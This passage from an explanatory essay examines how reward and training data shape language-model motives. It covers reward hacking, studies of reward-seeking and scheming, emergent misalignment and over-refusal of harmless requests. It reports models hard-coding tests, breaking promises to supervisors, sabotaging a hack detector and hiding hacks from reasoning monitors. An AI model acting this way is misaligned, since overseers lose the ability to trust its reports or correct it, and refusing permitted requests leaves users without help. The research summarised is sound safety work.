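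The bridge principle therefore holds only in a weaker form. A model that predicts well probably represents the differences that matter for common continuations, but it may not represent them in the form a scientist would choose or use them on a new problem. It is uncertain how far even this holds for a large language model, because the orbit model was trained only on positions, while a language model is trained on physics textbooks in which the next token often depends directly on Newton's law. A language model can learn to state the law and solve exercises with it, but it may not use the law when continuing a table of planetary positions. Fine-tuning tests like those of Vafa and colleagues are one way to find out whether it does.

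## What can be inferred from the reward a model was trained on

Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, so a forecaster has to know which responses the model was likely to try, as well as which ones would have been rewarded. People often overlook what the model was likely to try when they argue that it must want reward because developers trained it to maximise reward, or that it must cheat because cheating would have been rewarded.

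### How one update works

REINFORCE, the simplest of the methods called policy gradients, samples a response y to a prompt x and then changes the weights θ by

Δθ = α × (R − b) × ∇ ln π(y | x).

π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gave to the response it has just produced. The gradient ∇ ln π(y | x) lists, for each weight, how much the logarithm of that probability would rise if the weight rose slightly. Adding a small multiple of this list to the weights makes the response more probable. R is the reward, and b is a baseline, often the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. With that baseline, the update makes a response more probable if its reward is above the group's average and less probable if it is below. If every response in a group earns the same reward, R − b is always zero, which is why Olmo 3's developers dropped such groups. The learning rate α sets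 the step size. PPO, a widely used successor, works on the same principle but limits how far one update can move the policy.

The reward enters this formula only as a number that multiplies the gradient, and that number doesn't represent why the response scored well. Since ln π(y | x) is a sum over tokens, the same multiplier applies to every token of the response. If a coding assistant reasons about the test file, hard-codes twelve dates and adds a cheerful comment, a high score reinforces all three. Over many samples, the effects on irrelevant parts tend to cancel out, but training still reinforces whatever regularly accompanies a high score.

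The formula also covers only responses that the model produced. A hack that the model never samples never receives a reward, so no update reinforces it. Suppose a training run draws ten responses to each of 100,000 prompts. A hack with a probability of 1% per response will turn up about 10,000 times, while one with a probability of one in a hundred million has about a 1% chance of turning up even once.

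Training also reinforces rare hacks much more weakly on average. If a single adjustable number, the log-odds of hacking, controls the choice between a hack and honest work, the average update to that number is α × p(1 − p) × (reward for the hack − reward for honest work), where α is the learning rate and p is the current probability of the hack. This update is about a million times smaller when p is one in a hundred million than when it is 1%.

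A response can still become more probable without being sampled, because all responses depend on the same weights. Reinforcing one trick may therefore strengthen others that use the same computation. We cannot infer from the reward how far this effect generalises.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute kept the reward fixed and changed how models learned about the available hacks. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three known loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to everything, exit before the tests ran, or rewrite the test report.

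When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to exploit them under most training settings. In another version, the researchers left the description out of the prompt and first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the hacks. Both Olmo models still learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the researchers used both the documents and the prompt, all four learned to hack.

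The most likely explanation is that the GPT-OSS models rarely or never tried the hacks without the prompt. Golechha and colleagues had to adjust the training to encourage exploration before any model hacked in the version with documents alone. The two families also differ in that OpenAI had already post-trained the GPT-OSS models, while the Olmo models in that version started from checkpoints with no post-training.

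### The same reward from different starting models

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the new policy π close to the starting policy π₀. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the responses that the new policy produces. Training then aims to maximise

E[R] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E[R] is the average reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use to relate several methods of controlling what a model learns:

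π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z.

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of π*, the objective is β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

When a model chooses between two kinds of response, the formula multiplies the starting odds by exp(difference in reward/β). Suppose the reward is 1 for a hack and 0 for honest work, and β is 0.1. This multiplies the odds of hacking by e¹⁰, or about 22,026. A model that starts with a 1% chance of hacking ends with a 99.6% chance, as its odds go from 1:99 to about 222:1. If the starting chance is one in a hundred million, the final chance is only about 0.02%. Someone who knew only the reward could not tell which of these results training would produce.

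| Penalty strength β | Factor applied to the odds of hacking | Final probability, starting from 1% | Final probability, starting from one in a hundred million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 0.00015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.999% | 83% |

At a β of 0.1, the hack becomes more likely than not if its starting probability is above about one in 22,000. Halving β squares the factor by which training multiplies the hack's odds, so a modest change in a training setting can matter more than a large difference between starting models.

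The table gives the optimum, and a real training run may stop far from it. A hack with a starting probability of one in a hundred million would probably never come up in training, in which case its final probability would have little to do with the last column. Many runs have no KL penalty. Without one, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, however rare they were at first, and the outcome depends on which of them the model happens to produce during training. Bhalla and colleagues faced this problem when they wanted preference tuning to teach models certain artificial traits, some of which the models did not show by default. For each trait, they first rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts in the supervised fine-tuning data to show it. If a model hardly ever shows a trait beforehand, they consider it almost impossible to teach it in later training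 without damaging the model's other abilities.

A developer can estimate the starting probability of a common hack by sampling from the model before reinforcement learning begins. Sampling helps much less with rare hacks, and a capable model may have thousands of them, each improbable on its own but with a fairly high chance that at least one occurs. Even a good estimate of how often a model will hack would not establish what the model is trying to achieve when it does.

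### Whether trained models pursue reward

Reward is a multiplier in the formula that updates the model during training, although the word suggests something the model receives and enjoys. Once training ends, there is usually no reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, proposed replacing the word with "cognition-updater" to see which arguments about AI still seemed convincing.

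Turner's main example is an agent that learns to put rubbish in a bin because a person presses a button whenever it succeeds. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations active at that moment, which are mostly about rubbish and bins. The agent may later work out that the button causes the updates, but it won't necessarily try to press it, because no update has strengthened a computation aimed at doing so. If the agent has come to value binned rubbish, it even has a reason not to press the button, since doing so would train that value away.

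Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. He argued that reinforcement learning would not generally produce agents whose main motive is reward, although he expected some weaker interest in it.

Turner rejects the argument that training for high reward must eventually select agents that want high reward, pointing out that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care mainly about it. Motives are another case of underspecification, because selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always comes with it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects equally.

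A note added to the essay in 2023 limits its argument to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. These adjust the policy directly, without a separate model that predicts the results of actions. Some other systems use an estimate of reward to help choose their outputs, so it is accurate to call them reward optimizers in the ordinary sense. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, looks ahead through possible moves and favours those with the best estimated chance of winning. A chatbot can also generate several responses and return the one that a reward model scores highest.

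A more serious objection is that even model-free methods can produce a network that tracks reward without further weight updates. Suppose REINFORCE trains a simple network with no memory to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. The network learns to pull the left lever, and if the experimenter then freezes its weights and moves the reward to the right lever, it keeps pulling the left. A second network is also trained by REINFORCE, but it receives a record of its recent rewards, and the experimenter keeps switching which lever is rewarded during training. This network can learn to change levers after a few failures, and it will continue to do so with its weights frozen. A coding agent that reads test results as it works has similar information available.

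Language models raise another difficulty for the original argument. Turner assumed that an agent would develop other values before it understood what reward was, and acknowledged that he had not yet analysed models that start from pretraining. Pretraining exposes a model to text about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning, so later reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the first update. Turner has since withdrawn this part of the argument, and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer.

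By 2025 language models were hard-coding test answers often enough that people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. In December he replied that "reward hacking" covers two different things: specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended solution that scores well, and reward optimization, in which it tries to raise the score for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the program that calculates it. Hard-coding is specification gaming, and a model can do it out of habit or to pass the tests, without representing reward at all. Turner also thinks a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of its motive. A model that writes about getting a higher reward may be speaking loosely, copying what people have written about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else.

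Turner's distinction is sound, and it means that counting hacks cannot settle the debate. A useful experiment has to change what a model believes about its reward while keeping the task the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on synthetic documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the second's swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

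| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed about the grader. On a set of 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during training, though not on all of them. When the documents contrasted two authorities, neither of them a grader, the results changed comparatively little.

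These findings count against a strong reading of Turner's position, but they do not refute it. Højmark and colleagues use a broader definition of reward-seeking, under which a model only has to represent its grader and let beliefs about it guide its behaviour. Their method does not distinguish a model that values approval in itself from one that seeks it for some further purpose. In the promise test, the copies that broke their word still finished the task, so they were not choosing between reward and task completion. In one transcript that comes closer to that choice, a user asked for an odd number, metadata showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model disregarded the user. But the researchers picked that transcript for illustration, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour was.

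The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. So knowing that a model went through this kind of training is not enough to predict that it will seek reward.

### Motives that fit the same training

If a reward is compatible with several motives, a forecaster can at least work out which ones. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, do this by treating a model's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the model that influence its actions, perhaps only in certain contexts. A pattern's influence depends on how much the model's actions would change without it. Training selects the patterns whose influence it increases.

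Mallen and Shlegeris define a motivation as a pattern that favours actions it predicts will bring about a particular result. The result can be as large as long-term power or as small as a closing bracket after every opening one. They use the concept to describe and predict behaviour, and do not claim that researchers would find a separate component for each motivation inside the network.

Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In their example, a coding agent earns a reward equal to the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. Arrows run from the agent's actions to passed tests and a high score from the reward model, and from these to reward. Reward leads to the patterns behind those actions having influence in deployment, when people are using the model. That influence has further effects, such as long-term power.

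We can judge how well a motivation fits the training by finding its target on the graph and checking whether pursuing that target would also increase the motivation's influence. Suppose a motivation favours actions that raise the reward number stored in a log file. If the only way to raise the number is to pass more tests, training strengthens the motivation, because passing tests also raises the real reward. If the agent can edit the log directly, doing so leaves the real reward unchanged and does not strengthen the motivation. How well a motivation fits the training therefore depends on what the agent is able to do.

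Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motivation that fit the training in this example as well as possible.

| Kind of motivation | What it pursues | Why training favours it | Likely behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking, which includes reward-seeking | Reward, or another close cause of its own influence | More reward brings it more influence | Probably whatever training or evaluation would reward there |
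| Scheming | A later effect of having influence, such as long-term power | It needs influence to reach its aim, so it earns reward as a means | Attempts to gain power when the opportunity arises |
| A kludge, or patchwork of motives | Several causes of reward, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | With the right weighting, the motives together produce the highest-scoring behaviour | Depends on the mixture; possibly much the same as in training |

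All three motivations could produce the same hard-coded date converter, so the hack does not show which one a model has. The motivation the developers intended may fit the reward less well. If users want a general function but hard-coding earns more reward, training works against the wish to do what users want.

Developers could test for these motives by convincingly offering a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then try to train the tendency away. A model that cared about keeping its influence would refuse, to avoid revealing its motives. But a model with the intended motives would also refuse, so a refusal is less informative than an acceptance.

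Mallen and Shlegeris consider both how well a motivation fits training and what they call implicit priors, which are all the other reasons to expect one motivation more than another. They think that many current models stay closer to their pretrained behaviour because they never explored hacks that would have been rewarded, and so never learned them. A single general motive might also take fewer weights to represent than a patchwork of motives, which would favour fitness-seeking and scheming. The huge number of long-term aims compatible with scheming also counts in its favour. But a schemer has to reason from a distant aim to the task at hand, and training may favour quicker routes. A model that pursues reward as a means for long enough may also lose the original aim and keep only the pursuit of reward.

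Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian reasoning, which combines prior probabilities with evidence. The exponential formula has the same form, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. But developers can't sample motivations the way they can sample responses and count the hacks. The considerations about simplicity, number and speed favour different motivations, and Mallen and Shlegeris don't quantify them. Their model is useful for identifying which motivations a training process leaves open, but it gives little basis for choosing confidently between them.

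They also list several things that the basic graph omits. Developers retrain a model when they dislike what they find in testing, which penalises open reward-seeking but may favour a schemer skilled enough to pass the tests. The graph also assumes that the model is well informed about its situation, which may be false. The result of training may also depend on what happened earlier in it, so that a model punished early for a clumsy hack never tries the subtle version that would have been rewarded. In May 2026 Mallen added that he should have given more weight to reflection, in which a model changes its aims by thinking about them. He thought this might be the main cause of AI motivations. He also expects influences similar to human culture to matter more as AI systems share memories and communicate.

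Researchers have begun to replace some of these qualitative arguments with measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring how much each training pressure contributes to a trait becoming more common during reinforcement learning. Developers could eventually use it to find which part of a reward is driving an unwanted trait.

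### From coding hacks to sabotage

The strongest evidence that a flawed reward can affect behaviour outside the tasks it scored comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). The researchers started with a pretrained model and told it about several ways to cheat on coding tests, either in synthetic documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, which anyone who knew the reward and the prompt might have predicted.

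The model also pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious users in tests unrelated to its training tasks. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool about 12% of the time. Researchers call this pattern emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed examples. The coding environments did not reward sabotage. To predict the sabotage, a forecaster would have needed the further bridge principle that a model which learns to cheat on tests will treat cheating as acceptable in general.

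Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce this result with open models, and their experiment suggests that the bridge principle holds only some of the time. Their hacking models did misbehave, but the rate varied by model and by test. In the version with synthetic documents, two training runs of the 7-billion-weight Olmo model had average misalignment rates of 12.8% and 10.0% across the tests, and two runs of the 32-billion-weight model had rates of 6.3% and 5.7%. Most of the increase came from one test, in which a model could frame a colleague. The smaller model framed the colleague in 65% of cases in one run and 39% in the other, while its rates on the other tests were between 2.5% and 10%.

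Some of the misbehaviour cannot have come from the reward. In two of the four models, training on the documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found in their experiments. The smaller Olmo model also drifted slightly towards misalignment in a comparison run with the loopholes closed. The reward for hacking still made a clear difference in the larger Olmo model, but a forecaster relying on Anthropic's result would have expected a broader and more consistent effect than the open models showed.

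### Learning to hack from correct answers

In Anthropic's study, training rewarded hacks, but correcting the reward is not always enough to prevent hacking. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), by Azarbal and colleagues, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model coding problems along with a system prompt that encouraged it to hack. They discarded every response that contained a hack, removed the encouraging prompt, and fine-tuned the model on the remaining responses. Every training example paired an ordinary request with a correct, honest answer, but the trained model hacked more often than before.

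Azarbal and colleagues trace the effect to the reasoning that came before the answers. With the original prompt, the model had often thought about the tests and how to game them, even when it then solved the problem properly. Fine-tuning made both that reasoning and the honest code more likely. On later problems, the model was more likely to think about hacking the tests, and sometimes it did hack them.

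The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, but the result also bears on reinforcement learning. If the reward is 1 for honest solutions and 0 for everything else, and there is no baseline, REINFORCE makes the same update as fine-tuning on the honest responses, because it increases the probability of every token in them and ignores the other responses. The experiment differs from an ordinary training run in that the responses were generated with a different prompt from the one used in training. Without the generation prompt, the model would have produced fewer such lines of reasoning to reinforce. Even so, a developer who checks only the final answers cannot assume that training has reinforced only the intended way of reaching them.

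### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Scoring the reasoning as well may not solve the problem, because it can change what a model writes more than what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model.

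Over the course of training, language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26% more common. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the scoring process, the model mentioned hacks at roughly the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention its hacks less often.

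A rough calculation shows how misleading the wording was. Suppose that hacks increased by 26%, as the features that indicate them did. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would have been 126 at the end. Hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen by only about a tenth, from about 89 to 80, while hacks it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Most of the 61% drop must therefore have come from something else, such as briefer or less explicit mentions.

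This is unsurprising given the update formula. A response that hacks and discusses the hack earns the reward for passing the tests minus the penalty, while one that hacks without discussing it earns the full reward. Responses of the second kind were already common enough for training to find and reinforce. Google's account supports the prediction that a penalty on visible reasoning will favour undiscussed hacks if the model sometimes produces them, but it does not show how large the effect would be in a bigger model or a longer run.

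Golechha and colleagues found that a model's reasoning can become misleading even when nobody penalises the model for mentioning hacks. With a KL penalty, their 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack while its reasoning described a real attempt at the problem. Without the penalty, it was more likely to reason openly about the hack. This may be because the starting model seldom wrote about hacking, so the KL penalty discouraged such reasoning while the reward encouraged the hack itself.

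For the same reason, a fall in reported cheating needs careful reading. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) discusses a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks. Counting cases of cheating in finished work gives much better evidence of such a change than counting what models write about their intentions.

Some researchers are looking for ways to use a monitor without rewarding the hacks it misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose leaving the reward unchanged when the monitor detects a hack and confining the update to a designated set of extra weights, which the developers delete after training. In their experiments, this could remove both the hacks the monitor had caught and those it had missed, while the model still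 learned the intended task. They have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

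## What can be inferred from the contents of the training data

People often predict what a model will be like from the text it learned from, using the bridge principle that a property of the data becomes a property of the model. This principle holds in some experiments but not in others. It leads people to expect that a model trained on hateful posts will be hateful, that one trained on stories about rebellious machines will rebel, and that developers can prevent both by removing such text. In the experiments where it failed, models picked up a pattern that nobody had noticed or a tendency much broader than anything in the examples, and identical training responses had very different effects depending on the prompts paired with them.

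### Text about AI and the behaviour of AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the prediction about rebellious machines by comparing four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, whose pretraining text differed mainly in what it contained about AI. One model learned from about 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI and of sinister non-human minds using a blocklist, which flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

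The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to itself. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, so those questions test whether the effect extends to new situations.

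| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which extended to the held-out questions. The documents about bad behaviour made a small difference on the matching questions and none on the others. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% could both come largely from guesswork, or from firm choices that cancel out on average. The result is therefore stronger evidence that documents about good AI improve a model's choices than that documents about bad AI worsen them.

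Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, then asked the questions again with a prompt calling for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The model with documents about good behaviour chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model with ordinary text. But the model with documents about bad behaviour now also did better than the one with ordinary text. Someone who knew only that developers had added stories of treacherous AI, and therefore predicted more misaligned choices, would have been right before post-training and wrong after it.

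The timing of the documents also mattered. Tice and colleagues found that adding them only in the last 1% of pretraining changed the pretrained model's choices more than spreading about ten times as many throughout. Some of the models that received the bad examples late also stayed worse after post-training. So a complete list of the documents would not be enough for a forecast without their order in training.

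The models were small, and each was pretrained once per data mixture, without reinforcement learning. They were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much easier to test than behaviour over a long task. The comparison is still unusually good evidence about pretraining data, because researchers can rarely afford to repeat pretraining with only one part of the data changed.

### Patterns that nobody meant to teach

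Tice and colleagues knew which property they had added. Developers, however, usually assemble post-training data from many separate sets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and can overlook regularities within a set. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what may result. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

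The model could evidently add, so the wording of the question must have triggered the denial. Murray and colleagues asked many versions of a similar question, twenty times each. Haiku always answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" and to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" They found no clear rule for which wordings triggered the denial.

They built a search tool called SURF to look for such failures systematically. It starts with a description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a large collection of prompt features, such as formal vocabulary or a request for a one-word answer. A language model writes prompts that combine these features, the model under test responds, and a judge model scores each response. The tool then favours the features behind the highest scores and repeats the process. The table gives the percentage of the final 75 prompts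 from each search that produced a clear failure.

| Failure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
| Analysis that ignores the user's needs | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
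| Unneeded code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Unneeded mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |

A figure of 100% means that the search found 75 harmless prompts that the model refused, so these figures are not failure rates in ordinary use. A low figure may mean only that the search went badly. When the researchers reworded the prompts and sampled repeatedly, the failures generally recurred tens of per cent of the time, so they did not depend on the exact wording. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made the failures much rarer in Claude models.

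Murray and colleagues did not trace the arithmetic failure to its source, but they could trace other failures in Tülu 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers released the post-training data. Their second tool, TURF, takes a bad response, finds the training responses most like it, and identifies features their prompts share. Using it, they found, for example, that Tülu 3 tended to answer formally worded questions with code because elaborate vocabulary was concentrated in the coding data. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times, and 85% of those uses were in a single coding dataset.

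The number of examples of a pattern was a poor predictor of how widely a model would apply it. Only 220 of about 940,000 prompts used to train Tülu 3 were about who had made it, yet the model sometimes named its developer as the maker of other companies' models too.

In a failure similar to Haiku's, Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did. About 250 of its training examples asked when someone invented a thing they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response corrected the mistake. The developers wanted the model to reject false claims about inventions, but the examples fitted a simpler rule equally well, which was to reject any claim about an invention phrased that way.

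A match between the data and the failure could be a coincidence, so Murray and colleagues retrained models with different numbers of these invention examples. Removing the examples reduced false denials, and so did adding examples that properly answered questions of the same form with true premises. Every version of the model still rejected over 90% of the false claims. Removing the rest of the larger set that the invention examples came from, about 11,000 prompts that taught the model to push back, also reduced false denials. The two groups of examples had reinforced each other, which inspecting either alone would not have shown.

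These retraining experiments stopped at supervised fine-tuning. In the released versions of Tülu 3, preference tuning and reinforcement learning made some of the learned patterns stronger and others weaker, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which. Larger versions of the model also had these patterns.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Tülu 3 over-applied its lesson about inventions only to similar questions, but emergent misalignment is a much broader effect. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant answered programming requests with insecure code, although the user had not asked for the code to be insecure. The model then sometimes recommended violence as a quick way to get money, or argued for wiping out humanity, when the subject was unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*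 (Nadaf, 2026) reports that there were 6,000 training examples and that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a preregistered set of 48.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls from that work. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational material. The second control used nearly the same code as the original experiment, which suggests that insecure code alone is not enough to make a model malicious.

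Many other datasets produce emergent misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good responses. The controls showed almost no misalignment, which indicates that the responses caused the misalignment in the other models, rather than the subject matter or fine-tuning in general.

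Other experiments give less clear results. When Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. Nadaf also used a more sensitive measure, calculating how the first training update would change the probabilities of misaligned and aligned answers to unrelated questions. By this measure, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than educational code did, as expected, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that the two had in common.

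In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the answers with the most votes or those with the fewest. Both sets caused some broad misalignment, but the unpopular answers caused more. Fine-tuning can erode a model's earlier safety training whatever the new examples contain, so researchers who attribute misalignment to the contents need a control to show how much of it the contents explain.

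How thoroughly a model learns the examples matters too. In most of Zhang and colleagues' runs, misalignment on other subjects rose as the loss on the training data fell. A dataset may therefore look safer than another only because the researchers used a lower learning rate or stopped training sooner. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model could fit the data equally well and stay better behaved on other subjects. They trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, with a learning rate that fell smoothly in some runs and rose and fell repeatedly in others. None of these schedules produced a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower loss. The result covers one model and one dataset, but it suggests that the learning rate affects misalignment mostly by changing how well the model fits the examples.

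In principle, a model could have learned to give risky financial advice without changing in any other way. Zhang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that training reaches the broadly misaligned solution much more easily than this narrow one, and that the broad one is more stable. Researchers still disagree about why. Some think the examples strengthen a malicious persona the model could already simulate, others emphasise the intent that the data imply, and others point to the training process. Domingues and colleagues note that each explanation rests on experiments with different models, data and settings, which makes it hard to test one against another.

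Broad generalisation need not involve anything harmful. *Weird Generalization* (Betley et al.) reported that a model trained to use old names for birds began answering unrelated questions as though it were the nineteenth century. The training examples fit both a rule about birds (use their old names) and a rule about the date (answer as though it were the nineteenth century). A reader would probably notice only the first, because the examples are all about birds. Examples that combined the old names with modern facts would have counted against the rule about the date.

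Findings about emergent misalignment depend on how researchers measure it. A judge model usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment. Betley and colleagues counted scores below 30 as misaligned, while at least one later group has used a cutoff of 50. Some studies ask fewer than ten questions, whereas Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items to measure eight behaviours, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans, and left out items on the same subject as the training data. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in how they misbehaved. Someone could therefore correctly predict that a dataset will cause emergent misalignment without knowing whether the model will deceive users, give them dangerous advice or misbehave in some other way.

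### The same responses under a different prompt

The educational control suggested that an explanation in the prompt can limit what a model learns from a response. Inoculation prompting applies this idea in training. Developers add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct solutions to school mathematics problems, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The resulting model used Spanish and capitals even for general questions. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same solutions with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without that prompt, this model answered in English and still often used capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals. The training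 responses were identical in all three cases, so nobody could have told the resulting models apart by reading those responses alone.

The technique also works against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets: insecure code, examples of reward hacking, and statements of unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three had caused some broad misalignment, and the added prompt greatly reduced it. The models still learned the narrow behaviours, including writing insecure code.

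The researchers used a placebo to test whether any additional prompt would limit the effect by making training different enough from ordinary use. A prompt that said the model's code often had a subtle error limited the effect, but a very similar prompt that did not mention the errors did not. The prompt apparently has to describe the behaviour it is meant to contain.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. The next-token loss could produce this effect, because each update pushes up the correct token's score, before conversion to a probability, in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If a model asked a question in English gives a Spanish first word a probability of 1%, the push is proportional to 0.99. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises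 that probability to 95%, the push is proportional to 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. The capital letters are still surprising, so the model continues to learn them.

On this account, a prompt's effect depends on what the model has already learned to associate with it. Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob answers in Spanish and one called Alice answers in capitals. They then trained it on the capitalised Spanish solutions. The prompt "You are Bob." limited the learning of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak it, although it had not worked before the model learned about Bob. "You are Alice." limited the learning of capitals less strongly, and it is unclear why.

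The same account may explain why the model in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment hacked more after training on honest code. The researchers had removed the prompt that encouraged hacking, so nothing in the input explained the model's thoughts about gaming the tests. Training was therefore more likely to make the model think this way in general.

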